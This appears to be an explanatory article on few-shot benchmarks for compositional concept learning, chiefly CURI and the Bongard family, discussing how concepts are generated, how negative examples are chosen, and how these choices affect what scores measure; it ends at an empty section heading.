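# Few-shot benchmarks for compositional concept learning and what their scores measure

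## Few-shot episodes and compositional concepts

Few-shot benchmarks for compositional concept learning test how well a learner, usually a neural network, picks up a new concept from a handful of labelled examples when the concept combines parts the learner has met before. The parts may be colours and shapes, counts, words such as "all" and "not", or the ways a figure can move on a grid. People combine familiar concepts with little effort. For example, someone who has never come across the phrase "apartment dog" can still make a fair guess at which dogs it covers. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science build these benchmarks to find out whether trained networks have a similar ability.

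Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues (2021), in *CURI*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented word. A learner sees a scene that contains two blue spheres and hears that the scene is "daxy". The word might require "only blue spheres", "only spheres" or "only two objects". All three readings fit the example, and they come apart as soon as other scenes appear:

| New scene | "only blue spheres" | "only spheres" | "only two objects" |
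|---|---|---|---|
| Three blue spheres | daxy | daxy | not daxy |
| Two red spheres | not daxy | daxy | daxy |
| A blue cube and a green cylinder | not daxy | not daxy | daxy |

If a teacher adds that two red spheres are not daxy, that one label rules out both "only spheres" and "only two objects". If the teacher instead adds that three blue spheres are daxy, the learner can rule out "only two objects" but still cannot choose between the other two readings. With so few examples, the learner often has to act while several readings remain open, which is the uncertainty in CURI's full name, Compositional Reasoning Under Uncertainty.

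A small task of this kind is called an episode. Its labelled examples form the support set, and the new items to classify form the query set. In CURI, each set generally contains 5 positive and 20 negative scenes, all labelled according to one hidden concept. For each of CURI's tests, a network trains on 500,000 episodes in meta-training and is then scored on 20,000 more in meta-test, usually with concepts left out of meta-training. The network carries over a way of using support sets, since the meaning of "daxy" applies only within one episode.

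In ordinary image classification, a network trains on many images for each label in a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog", and is tested on new images with the same labels. In few-shot classification, the labels are also new at test time. For example, in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) trained a network on 1,200 of the 1,623 handwritten characters in a collection and tested it on the rest, with one or five drawings of each new character as the support set. A network retrained on five drawings would badly overfit, so it has to learn beforehand how to use a small sample.

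The concept an image illustrates also depends on the other images in the episode, whereas an ordinary classifier can label a picture of a cat on its own. *Bongard-LOGO* (Nie, Yu and colleagues, 2020) generated line-drawn puzzles in which an equilateral triangle may be an example of "equilateral triangle" or of "convex", and only the rest of the episode determines which.

Few-shot tests on handwritten characters treat each new character as an undivided class, whereas a compositional concept has parts. For example, "all objects are blue and have the same size" combines a colour, a comparison of sizes and the word "all". In most of CURI's tests, the new concepts are new arrangements of parts used in the training concepts.

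### Productivity, systematicity and inferential coherence

The vocabulary for this ability comes from a dispute about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted links. They argued that some features of thought make sense only if mental representations have parts, as sentences have words.

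Productivity is the capacity to form and understand indefinitely many thoughts or sentences by finite means. English speakers can understand a sentence about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, and longer sentences of the same kind, without having memorised them. Connectionists could resist the argument from productivity, since no actual person understands infinitely many sentences and some nested ones confuse almost everybody. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the limits lie in memory and attention, because more time or a pencil and paper often helps. But they did not want their case to depend on that reply.

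So they put more weight on systematicity, which doesn't assume that people can understand infinitely many sentences. Systematicity means that the ability to understand some sentences is tied to the ability to understand certain others. For example, no native speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily have such gaps, since they could learn any page without the rest.

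Inferential coherence is the corresponding claim about reasoning, that a person who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer P from "P and Q", because the two inferences have the same logical form. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it absurd to imagine a mind that could make this inference from conjunctions of two or four statements but not three.

The idea that thought has a sentence-like structure is called the language of thought, after Fodor's 1975 book. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists productivity, systematicity and inferential coherence among the arguments for it. Vedantam and colleagues cite Fodor's book when they use "productivity" and "inferential coherence" as names for tests in CURI.

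Benchmark builders have thus turned claims about minds into ways of dividing concepts between training and test. They measure systematicity by success on new combinations of familiar parts, and productivity by success on concepts that are longer or more complex than those in training. The match between claim and test is loosest for inferential coherence, which Vedantam and colleagues associate with a test where the training rules mention only red, blue and green and the test rules mention yellow. Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with applying one form of inference to different premises. They thought people acquire vocabulary piece by piece, so a learner may know "cat" without knowing what a deciduous conifer is. A network that does poorly on "yellow" has therefore not obviously shown the kind of gap that they thought human minds never have.

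Fodor and Pylyshyn also never denied that a network could behave systematically. Their complaint was that nothing in a connectionist architecture rules out a network that draws the longer inference but misses the shorter one, so any systematic behaviour is a product of the particular wiring and training. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) argue that a single network with compositional abilities would leave the 1988 argument standing, whereas a training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict it. On that reading, one good score is weak evidence against the argument, and it matters a good deal whether the score holds up with different concepts and a fresh training run.

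### The prototypical network

A standard baseline for few-shot episodes is the prototypical network, which Snell and colleagues introduced for classes treated as wholes and Vedantam and colleagues adapted to yes-or-no concepts. None of its steps involves a rule.

1. An embedding function $f$, which is itself a neural network, converts each scene in the support set into a list of numbers, that is, a point in space.
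2. The method averages the points of the positive scenes to get a positive prototype $c_p$, and the points of the negative scenes to get a negative prototype $c_n$.
3. It embeds a query scene $u$ with the same $f$ and measures the squared distance from $f(u)$ to each prototype.
4. It converts the two distances into a probability, so that the nearer prototype gets the larger share:

$$
p(\text{positive} \mid u) = \frac{e^{-\lVert f(u)-c_p\rVert^2}}{e^{-\lVert f(u)-c_p\rVert^2} + e^{-\lVert f(u)-c_n\rVert^2}}
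$$

Snell and colleagues justify the average in step 2 by noting that the mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the examples. Meta-training adjusts only $f$. For each query scene, it computes the probability of the correct label and changes $f$ slightly to raise that probability. At meta-test, $f$ stays fixed, and a new concept changes only the two prototypes.

Suppose that $f$ has learned to map each scene in the "daxy" episode to a two-dimensional point, with colour on the first axis (1 for blue, 0 for red) and shape on the second (1 for spheres, 0 for cubes). The two positive scenes in the support set both show blue spheres, so they map to (1, 1). The three negative scenes show red spheres, blue cubes and red cubes, which map to (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The positive prototype is then (1, 1) and the negative prototype is (⅓, ⅓).

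A query scene of blue spheres lies at squared distance 0 from the positive prototype and 0.89 from the negative one, so the network assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.89</sup>), or about 71%, that the scene is daxy. A scene of blue cubes lies at squared distances 1 and 0.56, which gives about 39%, and a scene of red cubes gets about 14%. With a threshold of one half, the network classifies all four kinds of scene correctly under the rule "only blue spheres".

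The network has done so by similarity alone. If colour and shape already have an axis each, it can handle "blue and spherical" even when no training concept combined those two words, because averaging preserves whatever the positive scenes share. This works only for properties that $f$ keeps. In this example, $f$ has no axis for number, so it maps two blue spheres and three blue spheres to the same point, and the network cannot arrive at the reading "only two objects".

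The method fails completely on some other combinations. Let the concept be "blue or spherical, but not both". The positive scenes are now blue cubes at (1, 0) and red spheres at (0, 1), and the negative ones are blue spheres at (1, 1) and red cubes at (0, 0). Both prototypes fall on (½, ½), so every query scene gets exactly 50%. Snell and colleagues showed that with squared distance the classifier has a straight boundary in the embedding space, and no straight line separates these four points. They conjectured that the embedding can learn whatever non-linearity a task needs, and a different $f$ could indeed make this concept learnable by giving the combination its own axis. But then $f$ does the composing, before the support set has any effect. The architectures that Vedantam and colleagues compare, including transformers and networks that process objects in pairs, are all different choices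 of $f$.

The baseline did very well for its time on undivided classes. Snell and colleagues reported 98.8% accuracy with a single drawing of each of five new characters. On photographs of five new kinds of object, where random guessing would give 20%, accuracy was 49.4% with one example of each and 68.2% with five.

### The benchmarks

CURI, the main example below, contains 14,929 concepts sampled from a grammar of properties, logical operators, counts and quantifiers. It presents scenes as images, as symbolic lists of objects or as sounds.

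The Bongard family descends from one hundred puzzles that the Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published in 1970. Each puzzle has six images that follow an unstated rule and six that break it, and the solver has to state the rule. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) explains that any rule separating the two sides is acceptable, so a puzzle may have several solutions. Nie and colleagues generated 12,000 problems in which the solver instead judges whether new images follow the rule. *Bongard-OpenWorld* (2023) uses the Bongard format with real-world images, and *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) groups it with three other real-image versions, Bongard-HOI, Bongard-RWR and Bongard-RWR+.

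In meta-learned sequence tasks, the learner translates made-up words into coloured symbols. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2023. If "dax" means a green circle, "dax fep" three green circles and "zup" a red circle, then "zup fep" should mean three red circles. The words change meaning between episodes so that a network can't simply memorise them.

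Compositional-ARC applies the idea to coloured figures on a ten-by-ten grid. In one episode, a figure's shape may mean that it rotates, its colour that it moves a step to the right, and a neighbouring object that it extends to the left. Twelve worked examples show these changes one at a time and in pairs, and the learner must draw the result when all three apply at once.

Compositional Few-Shot Testing comes from research on continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another. In *Does Continual Learning Meet Compositionality?*, Liao, Wei and colleagues first train a network on image classes such as "door and shirt" or "grass and table". They then freeze the part that extracts visual features and test whether the network can learn to recognise "grass and shirt" from a few labelled images.

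Scores on these benchmarks are not on a common scale. Random guessing gets half the answers right in Bongard-LOGO and almost none in Compositional-ARC, which requires producing an entire grid. Even scores from the same benchmark can measure different things. Liao and colleagues included a set of episodes made of entirely unseen concepts as a reference for the lower limit of few-shot accuracy. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (Nguyen-Lam, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses that set as its main measure and reports 93.46% accuracy. This is good evidence that the network's features transfer to new objects, but it doesn't measure how well the network recombines parts it has already learned.

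The same doubt can arise in a single episode. A network that sorts every query scene in the "daxy" episode correctly may have combined "only", "blue" and "spheres" for the first time. It may also have seen that concept in meta-training, or have learned "only spheres" in an episode whose query set happened to contain no red spheres. What must be true of the concepts, the examples and the scoring for a high score to show that the learner composes concepts?

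## How a benchmark generates its concepts

A few-shot benchmark needs many concepts and an unambiguous way to label scenes for each one. In CURI, Vedantam and colleagues get both from a grammar, a finite set of rules for building expressions out of smaller ones. They modelled the grammar on cognitive science research that treats human concepts as expressions in a language of thought. Each concept is a short program that takes a scene and returns true or false, and the scenes for which it returns true are the concept's positive examples.

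### CURI's concept language

The programs refer to objects through three variables, with $x$ standing for a single object, $S$ for the set of all objects in the scene, and $S_{-x}$ for all of them except $x$. Property functions look up colour, shape, material, size, horizontal position or vertical position. Applying "color?" to $x$ gives one value, such as blue, and applying it to $S$ gives the colours of all the objects. The image version has eight colours, three shapes (cube, sphere and cylinder), two materials (rubber and metal), two sizes and eight positions along each axis.

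Comparisons turn these values into true or false. A program can test whether two values are equal or, for sizes, positions and counts, whether one is greater. "And", "or" and "not" combine or reverse the results. For sets, "all" tests whether every member has a given value, "any" tests whether at least one does, and "count" gives the number that do. Each program also has a quantifier. With "exists $x$", the program is true if its conditions hold for at least one choice of $x$, and with "for all $x$", they must hold for every choice. The language needs no word for "left of", because a program can compare two horizontal positions.

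As an example, Vedantam and colleagues spell out "there is a blue object and all the others are squares":

$$
\text{exists } x \in S:\; \big(\text{color?}(x) = \text{blue}\big) \;\text{and}\; \text{all}\big(\text{shape?}(S_{-x}) = \text{square}\big)
$$

Rendered scenes use cubes instead of squares. A reader can evaluate the program by hand by substituting each object for $x$ and checking both conditions. Scene A contains a blue circle, a red square and a green square. Scene B is the same except that the green object is a circle.

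| Scene | Object chosen as $x$ | Is $x$ blue? | Shapes of the others | All squares? | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blue circle | yes | square, square | yes | true |
| A | red square | no | circle, square | no | false |
| A | green square | no | circle, square | no | false |
| B | blue circle | yes | square, circle | no | false |
| B | red square | no | circle, circle | no | false |
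| B | green circle | no | circle, square | no | false |

"Exists" requires only one true row, so scene A fits the concept and scene B does not. Both conditions use the same $x$, so the blue object must also be the one exempt from being square. A scene with a blue square, a green square and a red circle has a blue object and only one object that isn't square, but it fails because the exempt object would have to be the red circle, which isn't blue.

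The language covers much less than the human abilities that motivated it. Vedantam and colleagues begin their paper with categories that people make up for a purpose, such as things to take from an apartment in a fire. No CURI program can express such a category, because the grammar has no terms for use or value. It also has no terms for touching or containing, and the only counts it includes are one, two and three.

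### From two million samples to 14,929 concepts

Vedantam and colleagues sampled 2,000,000 programs from the grammar, with a maximum depth of six levels. They based the sampling probabilities partly on what people find easy to learn, so "or" appears less often. They then removed programs with certain faults. Some combined "for all $x$" with $S_{-x}$, which is a roundabout way to describe every object, because if all the others are blue for each object, then all the objects are blue. Some compared a property of $x$ with itself. Others compared a property across $S$ with the same property of $x$, although $x$ already belongs to $S$.

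For the next filter, the researchers rendered 990,000 scenes of two to five objects each and ran every remaining program on the list of objects behind each image. They kept only programs that were true of at least ten scenes and at most 10% of all scenes. The upper limit removes concepts that are nearly always true. The lower limit leaves enough positive scenes for an episode, which needs five for the support set and five for the query set. After these steps 14,929 concepts remained, fewer than one for every 130 samples, partly because random draws from a grammar repeat short programs many times.

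The 10% limit removes some of the simplest rules. If the eight colours are equally common, "there is a blue object" is true of about 23% of scenes with two objects and 49% of scenes with five, so it can't be a CURI concept. "All objects are purple" is true of about 1.6% of scenes with two objects and a smaller share of larger scenes, so it stays. Every CURI concept is therefore fairly rare, and a learner that called every scene negative would be right on at least 90% of randomly chosen scenes.

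Which concepts count as rare also depends on how the renderer places objects. Vedantam and colleagues report that colours, shapes, materials and sizes are spread almost evenly, but positions are not. The renderer scatters objects uniformly over the floor of a three-dimensional scene, but the camera views it from one side, so few objects appear in the part of the picture closest to the camera. Because of this bias, "some object has vertical position 6" passed the filter. If positions were evenly spread, it would be true as often as "some object is blue", and the filter would have removed both.

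### The prior weight

CURI does not treat the surviving concepts equally. Each concept $h$ has a weight that shrinks with its length $\ell(h)$:

$$
w(h) \propto e^{-0.2\,\ell(h)}
$$

The length is the number of symbols in the program when each operator is written after the things it operates on, a notation that needs no brackets. "All objects are purple" becomes "$x$, color?, purple, =, for-all", which has five symbols and a weight proportional to $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. "There is a blue object and all the others are cubes" becomes "$x$, color?, blue, =, $S_{-x}$, shape?, cube, all, and, exists", which has ten symbols and a weight proportional to $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. The shorter concept gets about 2.7 times the weight of the longer one, and about 20 times the weight of a concept with twenty symbols. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights of all concepts in the training or test set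 gives the concept's probability.

The weight is the prior of the ideal learners with which Vedantam and colleagues compare their networks, and it also sets how often a concept appears in episodes. A network's average score over the 20,000 test episodes therefore depends more on any one short concept than on any one long concept. Meta-training has 500,000 episodes and at most 14,929 concepts, so a training concept appears more than 33 times on average, and a short one much more often.

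The appendix lists thirteen concepts with high weight. Eight concern position, such as "some object has a vertical position greater than 6", and the other five count objects of one colour. None mentions shape, material or size. The list is only illustrative, but it fits the effect of the filter, because with only two materials and two sizes, a short rule about either tends to be true of too many scenes. For several of the position rules, a network mostly needs to detect an object low in the picture, so success on those is weak evidence that it can combine properties.

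### Synonyms

Two different programs can be true of exactly the same images. Vedantam and colleagues call such programs synonyms, and they looked for them by comparing the programs' results on all 990,000 scenes. Some synonyms follow from logic, such as "A is greater than B" and "B is less than A". Others hold only because of the images. No object in CURI is larger than "large", so a condition that rules out larger objects changes nothing. Most concepts have no synonym, but the largest group contains 80 programs. The list of thirteen high-weight concepts includes "exactly two objects are grey" twice, with the two sides of the equation swapped. The figure of 14,929 is therefore a count of programs, and the number of different rules is smaller.

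Synonymous programs give the same answer on every scene, so having several of them doesn't harm an ideal learner. But their weights add up, which affects which meaning the learner favours. Four ten-symbol synonyms have a combined weight of 0.54, more than the 0.37 of a single five-symbol program. In one of the sample episodes in the appendix, three ways of writing "all objects are purple" together have about 99.5% of the probability.

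Synonyms can also undermine the division between training and test. If a test concept has a synonym in training, a learner that has only memorised the training concepts could label every scene correctly. Vedantam and colleagues kept synonyms together in their Concept IID split, which divides the concepts at random. They describe no such step for the other splits, which mostly sort concepts by the words they contain.

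One of these splits holds out certain pairs of colour and material words, including "purple" with "rubber" but not "purple" with "metal". Rubber and metal are the only materials, so "all objects are purple and rubber" is true of the same scenes as "all objects are purple and not metal". The rule would put the first program in the test set but allow the second in training. Padding could have a similar effect in the split that trains on short concepts and tests on long ones. "All objects are purple" has five symbols, and adding "and not larger than large" brings it to eleven, enough to put it among the long concepts without changing any labels.

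How much this matters depends on how many such pairs the splits contain, which Vedantam and colleagues don't report. There may be few, since most concepts have no synonym. But even the random split allows near-synonyms. The sample episode above comes from that split's test set, and its true concept is "all objects are purple and every horizontal position is less than 8". Objects cluster towards the centre of the picture, so this rule should differ from plain "all objects are purple" on few scenes. Two concepts count as distinct if they differ on even one of 990,000 scenes, so the random split may place one in the training set and the other in the test set.

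### Concepts as drawing programs

In Bongard-LOGO, a concept starts from a program that draws pictures. Nie and colleagues used LOGO, a language in which commands move a pen, called a turtle, that leaves a trail. They allowed two commands, line and arc, each with a stroke style, a length and an angle. The five styles are normal, zigzag, and strokes made of small triangles, circles or squares. For example, "line(zigzag, 0.5, 0.5)" draws a zigzag line.

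The 12,000 problems are of three types:

- In 3,600 free-form problems, the concept is the program itself. The generator picks two to nine commands at random and tries again if the strokes overlap too heavily to read. Each concept appears in only one problem.
- In 4,000 basic-shape problems, the concept is one or two of 627 shapes that people designed, such as a fan next to a trapezoid. Stroke style no longer matters, so a zigzag trapezoid is still a trapezoid.
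- In 4,400 abstract problems, the concept is one of 25 attributes, such as "convex" or "symmetric", or a combination of them.

In every type the generator randomises position, orientation and size so that none of them can give the answer away.

The programs let the builders control difficulty precisely, for example by making a test concept one command longer than any in training or by changing a single command to produce a near miss. The builders could also check whether the drawings were simply hard to see. Trained on 28,000 labelled images, an image network of the kind used in the benchmark recognised convex shapes in new images with 97.0% accuracy. Its difficulty on the benchmark was therefore in working out from twelve pictures that the concept was convexity.

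The test set has four parts. The table below gives the original results from 2020, where guessing would score 50%. The networks were small by today's standards, and their scores are not a guide to how current models perform.

| Test set | What is new | Best of the eight main networks | Network pre-trained to recover programs | People who followed the instructions carefully | People who skimmed them |
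|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form (600 problems) | Programs one command longer | 66.3% | 68.2% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| Basic shapes (480) | New pairs of shapes | 73.3% | 75.7% | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| Combined attributes (400) | New pairs of familiar attributes | 63.9% | 67.4% | 90.7% | 71.0% |
| New attribute (320) | "Has eight straight lines" | 65.4% | 71.5% | 90.7% | 71.0% |

People have the same score in the last two rows because Nie and colleagues tested them on both sets together. Only twelve people took part, each doing twenty problems per test set, so the human figures are rough, but the gap between people and the networks is far too large to be explained by the small sample. Pre-training a network to recover the drawing programs helped on all four sets, and most on the new attribute.

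A LOGO program can generate examples of a concept, but it is bad for judging whether a new picture fits. It specifies how to draw one shape, and several programs can draw the same shape, so judging a picture requires knowing how it was drawn. A CURI program, by contrast, can label any scene. Bongard-LOGO's concepts also describe only shapes, not relations between objects, counts of objects or quantifiers such as "all but one". Its free-form concepts are sequences of strokes that people have no name for.

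### Rules with their own checkers

In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) built Bongard-Forge100k, in which each rule comes with a description in words, a formal specification, a sampler that produces scenes and a checker that decides whether a scene obeys the rule. The 62 base rules cover matters such as counting, containment, symmetry and contact, several of which CURI's grammar leaves out. One rule is "there are more outline-only objects than filled ones". Joining rules with "and" gives 40 combinations for training and 24 others that appear only in the test set.

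The checker lets the generator vary everything that the rule doesn't mention while keeping the label certain. The generator also discards a problem if a simple statistic, such as the number of objects, would separate the positive panels from the negative ones. The drawback is that the list of rules is short. The benchmark has 108,797 problems, but the 3,500 with new combinations come from only 24 rules, about 146 problems per rule. Errors can also arise in steps that the checker doesn't cover. The researchers inspected 1,000 test problems by hand and found and corrected 34 with an ambiguous or invalid answer option.

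On the new combinations, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol chose the right rule from a list of options 84.09% of the time, but stated the rule correctly in its own words only 5.31% of the time. The first score alone doesn't show that it had mastered the combinations. With options, it scored only 68.81% on familiar kinds of rule, which were supposed to be easier, most likely because the wrong options were easier to eliminate for the new combinations.

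The second figure may be too low. Xu and colleagues had a small language model mark the explanations by comparing them with the intended rule, so it could reject a different rule that also separated the two groups. They report that this judge agreed with people 94% of the time on a sample of 400. This is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because if about one answer in twenty is right, a judge that rejected everything would agree with people about 95% of the time.

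They also reversed the task, giving models the rule in words and asking for a program that draws scenes obeying or breaking it. On the 24 new combinations, 83.40% of the scenes from GPT-6-Sol's programs were correct. So the model could apply most of the rules when given them, but had trouble finding them from pictures and putting them into words. Smaller models the researchers trained for both tasks had the same weakness. In one test on new combinations, 50.09% of scenes were correct when the model worked from the true rule, and 21.20% when it worked from its own guess.

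### Free-form concepts

The third source of concepts is people. Bongard made his puzzles by hand, and later enthusiasts expanded the collection to a few hundred. *Bongard-OpenWorld* takes most of its 1,010 concepts from image captions on the web and the rest from paid annotators. Such concepts can involve nearly anything, including general knowledge that a grammar of colours and shapes would lack, such as which animals belong to the cat family.

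These benchmarks have no program that assigns the labels, and replacing it takes a lot of work. Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) built *Bongard-RWR+* from 60 puzzles that used real images to express ideas from the handmade collection, such as "arrows pointing in different directions". One model described each image, another wrote fifteen variations of the description, and a third turned these into new images. A person then checked every image and rejected those that missed the concept or included something from the opposite side. This yielded 5,400 problems, 100 for each of 54 puzzles. The other six puzzles were dropped because the process could not produce enough faithful images. As with CURI's 10% limit, the construction method determined which concepts were included, in this case favouring those an image generator can draw.

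Free-form concepts also have no complete list of alternatives. Pawlonka and colleagues point out that a puzzle about "vertical" things is easier if it shows a tree, a building and a standing person than if it shows several trees, which might suggest "nature" or "green" instead. In CURI, one can list every concept that fits a support set and calculate how an ideal learner would weigh them. Nobody can list every English phrase that fits six photographs, so there is no comparable way to calculate how well an ideal learner could do from the same photographs.

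Counting concepts doesn't tell us which kind of benchmark is broader, either. Pawlonka and colleagues count 627 concepts in Bongard-LOGO, but that is the number of designed shapes and leaves out the 3,600 free-form programs. Bongard-OpenWorld has more concepts than Bongard-Forge100k has rules, but it has only one problem per concept, so it can't test whether a learner handles the same concept consistently in different pictures.

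Some recent solvers combine a fixed grammar with open vocabulary, which benchmark builders could do as well. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* pairs programs, for geometric precision, with rules in ordinary language. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, keep the logical words fixed and use a vision-language model to name the objects, properties and actions in each task's images. A search then looks for the program, such as "there are candles and a birthday cake", that best separates the positive images from the negative ones. With InternVL3-8B, one of the smaller models they tested, this raised average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on positive and negative images) over five datasets from 57.4% to 70.9%. The grammar still limits what the solver can learn. If the vision-language model never names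 the birthday cake, no program in the search can include it.

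## How negative examples are chosen

A varied set of positive examples rules out concepts that are too narrow, but only negative examples can rule out concepts that are too broad, because any scene that fits a concept also fits every broader one. In the "daxy" episode, for example, more scenes with only blue spheres would never have ruled out "only spheres".

### One random negative and one well-chosen one

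Vedantam and colleagues use the concept "all objects are blue and have the same size" as an illustration. If the support set contains five positive scenes, such as two small blue cubes or three large blue spheres, all five also fit two broader concepts, "all objects are blue" and "all objects have the same colour". The teacher then adds one negative scene. The table shows which concepts each of two possible negative scenes would fit.

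| Scene, labelled negative | "all blue and the same size" | "all blue" | "all the same colour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, green sphere, grey cylinder | no | no | no |
| Large blue cube, small blue cube | no | yes | yes |

The scene with three colours is a typical random draw. It fits none of the three concepts, so its negative label is consistent with all of them and doesn't help the learner choose between them. The scene with two blue cubes fits both rival concepts, so its negative label rules out both.

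Randomly drawn scenes seldom rule out a rival rule. If colours, sizes and numbers of objects (two to five) are evenly distributed, a random scene rules out "all the same colour" about 3.4% of the time and "all blue" about 0.24% of the time. Twenty random negatives therefore have about a 50% chance of ruling out the first rule and less than a 5% chance of ruling out the second.

The same weakness affects the test. A learner that wrongly settled on "all objects are blue" would correctly classify every positive query scene and 99.8% of random negative ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 99.9%. If the negative query scenes all showed blue objects of different sizes, the same learner would misclassify them all and score 50%.

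CURI keeps only concepts that are true of at most 10% of scenes, so a random scene has at most a 10% chance of ruling out any particular rival concept. A rival that is true of 1% of scenes is consistent with a set of twenty random negatives at least 82% of the time.

### CURI's two sampling procedures

Vedantam and colleagues built episodes with both kinds of negative. They call random ones easy negatives and sample them as follows:

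1. Draw a target concept from the training concepts, with shorter concepts coming up more often.
2. Draw five scenes at random from those that fit the target. These are the positives.
3. Draw 20 scenes at random from the whole collection. These are the negatives.
4. Run the target's program on the 20 scenes and move any that fit to the positives.

The procedure for hard negatives has the same first two steps and then looks for rivals:

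1. Draw a target concept, as before.
2. Draw five positive scenes, as before.
3. Find other concepts that are also true of the positives.
4. Pick scenes that fit one of these rivals but not the target. If there are none, use random scenes until there are 20 negatives.
5. Move any negative that fits the target to the positives.

The query set comes from a second run of the same steps with the same target.

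The relabelling step matters mostly for easy negatives. If a target is true of 10% of scenes, two of the 20 random scenes will fit it on average, which leaves seven positives and 18 negatives. This is why CURI's sets usually, but not always, have five positives and 20 negatives. In the hard procedure, step 4 has already checked the target, so relabelling can affect only the random scenes that fill empty places. The 2020 version of the paper by Vedantam and colleagues describes both procedures without relabelling. Anyone who followed that version exactly would mislabel as many as a tenth of the easy negatives and penalise a learner for correct answers.

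The query set has its own five positives, so it also has its own rival concepts. The procedure does not ensure that the query scenes test a rival that the support set did not rule out, so a learner can hold a wrong concept after the support set and still classify every query scene correctly.

The rivals in a single episode can also be nearly identical. In one sample episode from the 2020 version, the target is "there is an object whose vertical position exceeds its horizontal position, and all the others have vertical position 5". The five rivals that the appendix lists as sources of negatives all contain the condition that every object's vertical position exceeds its horizontal position, and three differ only in whether they exempt brown, yellow or purple objects. The negatives were still enough here, since the target ended with nearly all of the probability. But twenty scenes from five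 such similar rivals are much less informative than twenty from unrelated ones.

A narrow choice of negatives can make a prototypical network misclassify scenes. The network in the earlier example places scenes by colour and shape, with blue spheres at (1, 1). If the target is "only blue spheres" and every negative comes from the rival rule "only blue objects" and shows blue cubes, at (1, 0), then red spheres, at (0, 1), are closer to the positive prototype than to the negative one. The network gives them a 73% probability of being positive, whereas it classified them correctly with the mixed negatives in the earlier example. An ideal learner would also be in doubt, because the blue cubes don't rule out "only spheres", but the network can't represent that doubt as a choice between two rules.

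### Held-out concepts as rivals

The published procedure draws the target of a training episode from the training concepts, but it searches for rival concepts in the full set of 14,929. If the code does the same, held-out test concepts affect which scenes are selected during training.

One of CURI's splits holds out every concept that mentions purple, cyan or yellow. The rivals in the sample episode above include "every object is purple or has a vertical position greater than its horizontal position". In a training episode, such a rival could supply negative scenes in which a purple object is the exception to the position rule. The network would then practise separating scenes that differ in whether an object is purple, a distinction the held-out concepts require, even though it would never see a training episode whose target names purple.

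If held-out concepts were used to choose negative examples in training episodes, the comparison with the weak oracle would be uneven. The weak oracle is an ideal learner that knows only the training concepts, and Vedantam and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign that a network has gone beyond those concepts. Part of a network's lead could instead come from seeing scenes chosen using held-out concepts. This exposure might also hurt the network, because a held-out concept would appear in training only as a wrong answer, and the network could learn to avoid it. Any benefit must have been small on the colour split, where no network scored above 15.9% on CURI's stricter measure, mean average precision. Networks did much better on the other splits, but the published results aren't enough to separate the two effects there. Benchmark builders could avoid the problem by using only training concepts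 to choose the negatives in training episodes.

### What hard negatives do to the scores

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a learner ranks the scenes that fit a concept above the others in a pool of 44,787 scenes. Vedantam and colleagues calculate the compositionality gap as the mAP of an ideal learner that knows all the concepts minus that of the weak oracle. The gap was 5.5 ± 1.4 points smaller on average with random negatives. The held-out concepts were the same in both conditions, so the amount of new composition a split demands depends on the negatives as well as the concepts.

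The likely reason is that near misses rule out training concepts that approximate the held-out one. Suppose the held-out concept is "all objects are purple and rubber" and the training concepts include "all objects are purple". Random negatives are usually consistent with the training concept, so the weak oracle can use it to rank the scenes fairly well. A near miss, such as a scene of purple metal objects, rules that concept out, and the weak oracle has to use a worse one. The same scene helps the learner that knows every concept, because it leaves fewer wrong concepts to consider.

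The networks also did worse with hard negatives. The table gives mAP scores, in per cent, for two of them. One received a symbolic list of the objects and compared the objects in pairs, and the other received images and averaged over the parts of each image. Each network was tested with the same kind of negative it was trained with.

| Held-out concepts | Symbolic, easy negatives | Symbolic, hard negatives | Image, easy negatives | Image, hard negatives |
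|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 68.2 | 60.7 | 65.1 | 56.7 |
| Certain pairs of colour and material | 66.5 | 55.1 | 64.4 | 34.5 |
| Certain counts | 67.9 | 57.4 | 62.2 | 48.5 |
| Any that mention purple, cyan or yellow | 18.6 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 15.1 |

On pairs of colour and material, the image network was 2 points behind the symbolic one with easy negatives and about 21 points behind with hard negatives. A researcher who had used only easy negatives would have concluded that the two networks recombine colours and materials about equally well.

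The support sets changed in both training and testing, but the definition of the mAP pool did not, so harder test scenes don't explain the drop. Hard negatives carry more information for an ideal learner, yet the networks performed worse with them. Averaging may partly explain this. Near misses resemble the positives, and each differs from them in its own way, so their average blurs the differences that make them useful.

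On the counting split, the best networks beat the weak oracle with easy negatives but fell below it with hard ones. Vedantam and colleagues conclude that the networks generalise poorly in counting. The evidence is weaker than for the other splits, since the test set has only 47 concepts and the best network's score with easy negatives had a standard deviation of 8.5 points over three training runs. Still, that network scored more than ten points lower with hard negatives, and a reader who saw only the results with easy negatives would have concluded that the networks generalised beyond their training concepts.

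Felix Hill and colleagues found a similar effect in *Learning to make analogies by contrasting abstract relational structure* (2019). Their networks saw a relation in one row of pictures and had to choose the picture that continued the same relation in another row. Training worked best when each wrong option completed some other relation, so that a network had to work out which relation the first row showed. This choice of options mattered more than the architecture. Vedantam and colleagues cite the result in the CURI paper and add that benchmark builders can use the compositionality gap to measure the effect of their negatives without reference to any particular network.

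### What the negatives can still miss

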